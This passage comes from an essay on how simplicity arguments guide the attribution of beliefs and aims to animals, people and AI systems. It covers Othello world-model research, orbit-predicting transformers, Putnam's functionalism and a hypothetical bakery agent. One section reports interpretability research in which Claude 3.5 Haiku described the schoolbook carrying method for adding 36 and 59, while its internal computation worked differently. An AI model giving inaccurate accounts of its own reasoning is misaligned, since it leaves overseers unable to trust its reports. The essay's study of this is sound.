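Here a is how much better off he thinks he is with the umbrella if it rains, and b is the same for sun. On the first explanation, a is 5 and b is −1, because the umbrella is a nuisance on a dry day. If his credence in rain is 0.8 on a cloudy morning, his expected gain from taking the umbrella is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. If it is 0.1 on a clear morning, the expected gain is −0.4, so he leaves the umbrella behind. On the other explanation, a is −1 and b is 5, and his credence in rain is 0.2 when it is cloudy and 0.9 when it is clear. The expected gains are again 3.8 and −0.4. The two explanations predict the same behaviour and have the same number of parameters.

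Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, because it has the man treat clouds as a sign of sun. But rejecting it for that reason means assuming that he responds sensibly to evidence, an assumption that interpreters should make under David Lewis's principle of charity. We could instead reject it by assuming that, like most people, he dislikes getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which desires are likely. We can't establish them by observing his behaviour. Asking him doesn't help unless we also assume that he is sincere and that by "rain" he means rain.

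Smolin and Wilder's requirement that β be positive, so that a higher credence z makes a yes more likely, is an assumption of this kind. Since logit(1 − z) = −logit(z), they could have replaced every z with 1 − z, reversed the sign of every β, and fitted the decisions exactly as well. On that reading, the language model believes that sick patients are healthy and prefers to screen healthy patients. The model's stated probabilities count against this reading only if we assume that they report its credences. Both assumptions are reasonable for a model trained to follow instructions and answer questions truthfully, but they would be riskier for a system whose aims we knew nothing about.

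Looking inside a system can help us work out what it believes and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong hand at poker and calls, so that she and her opponent Bob must show their cards. She may want to win his money and believe, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confident manner, that his is better. If we could see that the procedure in her head estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when the estimate was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know that a particular state stood for her chance of winning, which requires a theory of what internal states mean, and we can't get that theory from simplicity alone.

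### A board inside the network

Parsimony has also led people to credit systems with too little. Gilestro mentions New Caledonian crows, which can bend wire into hooks to reach food. Sceptics attributed each new feat to instinct, then to conditioned reflexes, then to some narrow adaptation. It took decades for the crows to be widely recognised as causal reasoners.

A similarly modest explanation of language models is that they learn only "surface statistics", meaning correlations between words without any model of what the words are about. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million games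 of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as E6, and had to predict a legal next move. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor any description of the board.

The network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on a full set of games was 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that the network is very unlikely to be a lookup table.

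Ruling out memorisation still left the possibility of subtler correlations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with a story. In it, a creature outside your window has been listening to your games and starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. You go outside and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current board. You would conclude that the creature was keeping track of the game. To make sure, you could swap one seed and listen for a change in its calls.

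Li and colleagues did the equivalent. They trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activity so that a probe would read one square differently, for example black instead of white, and let the network continue. If the network was using this representation, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. When judged against that board, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have been recalling similar positions.

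These results are strong evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The representation also turned out to be simpler than it first looked. Li and colleagues had needed fairly complex probes to read it because they classified discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) showed that simple linear probes worked if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was.

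Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, since probes can pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they could map the internal states of one onto those of another with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence of a board model than the earlier work. But the networks all learned from the same games, so what they share may be other features that help to predict moves rather than a board. After training on all the random games, the networks made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when predicting a single move, but their error rates rose to about 3 to 6% when predicting two moves in a row.

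In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns a new task. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on a few labelled games, and examined how it labelled the rest. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that relied on the board should give those sequences the same label, and should usually distinguish sequences that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning Othello therefore hadn't made the transformer any better at using the board on a new task.

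When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the whole Othello board, the drawings often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real board. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to play. Vafa and colleagues also cite work suggesting that an Othello network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each handle a small part of the task.

Despite these findings, the interventions still show that the network uses something like a board when it picks a move. But a belief can normally be used for many purposes. Someone who believes that E6 is black can use that belief to choose a move, count the black discs or describe the game to a friend. The network's representation seems to be tied to picking moves.

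Neither side's appeal to simplicity predicted this result. One side thought surface statistics were the simpler explanation because they required no hidden board. The other thought a board model was simpler because the rules of Othello are short, whereas a list of correlations that predicted legal moves so well would be enormous. Both assumed that the network would use the method they considered simplest. But training only adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and a collection of overlapping rules may be easier to reach in small steps than a short general rule.

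Vafa and colleagues found a clearer example when they trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets. Its predictions were almost perfect, and the simplest explanation would have been that it had learned Newton's law of gravity, which fits on one line. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that described its answers, but got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. An algorithm given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

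### How Claude adds

When a person gets a sum right and can say how she did it, the simplest assumption is usually that she did what she says. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined whether this is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same tracing method that found its internal representation of Texas. They traced how it added 36 and 59 to get 95. Part of the network estimated the total, while another part worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The network then combined the two results. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

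The assumption that the sum and the explanation had a common source was wrong. Claude had learned to add during training, by whatever method worked for a network of its kind, and had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. The mistake would have been easy to miss, since the school method gives the right answer and Claude described it correctly.

People make similar mistakes about themselves. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the rightmost pair, but when asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings and nobody mentioned the position. It would be absurd to conclude that the shoppers had no beliefs. Likewise, Claude's wrong account of its method doesn't show that it has no belief about what 36 and 59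 add up to. But it is a reason to check a model's account of its reasoning against what happens inside it.

### One brain state for each mental state

Parsimony can also mislead people when they choose a whole theory of mind. Smart thought it simplest to identify each kind of sensation with a kind of brain process. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that this was almost certainly false. If pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, then every creature that can feel pain, including reptiles and octopuses, must be capable of that state. The octopus's brain evolved separately from ours and is built very differently. Putnam added that the theory would fail if people and octopuses shared even one mental state, such as hunger, that corresponded to different physical states in each, and he thought it overwhelmingly likely that we could find one.

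The identity theory is simpler than a theory with a different physical state for each species, because it needs only one kind of physical state for pain and one for hunger. But nearly all the evidence for it came from people and other mammals, whose brains are alike because they inherited them from common ancestors. The theory assumes that what holds for mammals holds for every creature with a mind. Putnam argued for functionalism, which is also a simple theory but finds the similarity between people and octopuses in how their states work rather than in what those states are made of.

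David Lewis replied that pain might be one physical state in people and another in octopuses, just as the winning lottery number may be 17 one week and 31 the next. This saves a form of the identity theory but gives up much of the simplicity that made it attractive. It also needs an explanation of why both states count as pain, and Lewis's was that they play the same causal role.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale gave a different reply in 1999, saying that arguments like Putnam's rely on a description of hunger broad enough to cover both people and octopuses, but a description of brains too detailed for the two to match. If both were described at the same level of detail, the mismatch might disappear. An octopus's hunger may differ from ours in many ways, and neuroscientists often treat areas of monkey and human brains as the same despite small differences. This is a good objection to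 anyone who thinks the octopus example easily settles the matter. Putnam needs evidence that the same mental state, described in reasonable detail, occurs with really different brain states.

The reply is less useful against belief in machines. A description broad enough to cover both neurons and computer chips would have to be based on what they do, which is what functionalists say matters. However, functionalists can't simply cite believing machines as a counterexample to the identity theory, because an identity theorist will deny there are any. They need cases like the octopus, which both sides already accept has a mind.

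### When to trust the simpler explanation

Suppose an AI agent that manages a bakery's orders seems to believe that Thursday's flour delivery is cancelled. It orders flour from another mill, plans less bread for Friday, and tells the man who unloads the lorry that he can stay at home. As with the chatbot that told the nurse where the pills were, the simplest explanation seems to be that the agent stored one fact and used it three times. The simplicity of this explanation is evidence for it only under certain conditions.

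There has to be a rival explanation that predicts something different, such as that the word "cancelled" in an email triggers three separate habits. The owner could test this by telling the agent that the mill has flooded and no lorry can leave before the weekend. If the agent responds in the same three ways even though the message doesn't contain "cancelled", a single stored fact becomes more plausible. Without such a test, the two sides can only argue about whether one fact is simpler than three habits, as psychologists did about chimpanzees.

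Other common causes have to be unlikely. The agent's instructions may list exactly these three steps for a cancelled delivery, or its training text may include a bakery manual that does. In either case, the steps would agree because a person had already thought them through. A problem that the manual doesn't cover would be a better test, for the same reason that Pfungst used sums to which no questioner knew the answer.

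Inferring a belief from the agent's behaviour also requires an assumption about its aims. If it wanted the bakery to run out of bread, ordering more flour would suggest that it expected the Thursday delivery to arrive and wanted to avoid blame for the shortage. The agent's instructions and its behaviour in other tasks can provide evidence about its aims, but only if we assume that it is roughly rational.

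Finally, there should be a reason to expect this kind of system to be simple in the way the explanation is. Limited storage puts some pressure on a network to store a fact once and reuse it, but the Othello and orbit results show that a network may still rely on many narrow rules. Researchers can therefore test the explanation by finding the state that seems to represent the cancellation and changing it. If only the flour order changes, the agent has at least two separate states where the simplest explanation posited one. If they can neither look inside the agent nor vary what it learns, they should leave open whether it has one belief or three habits.
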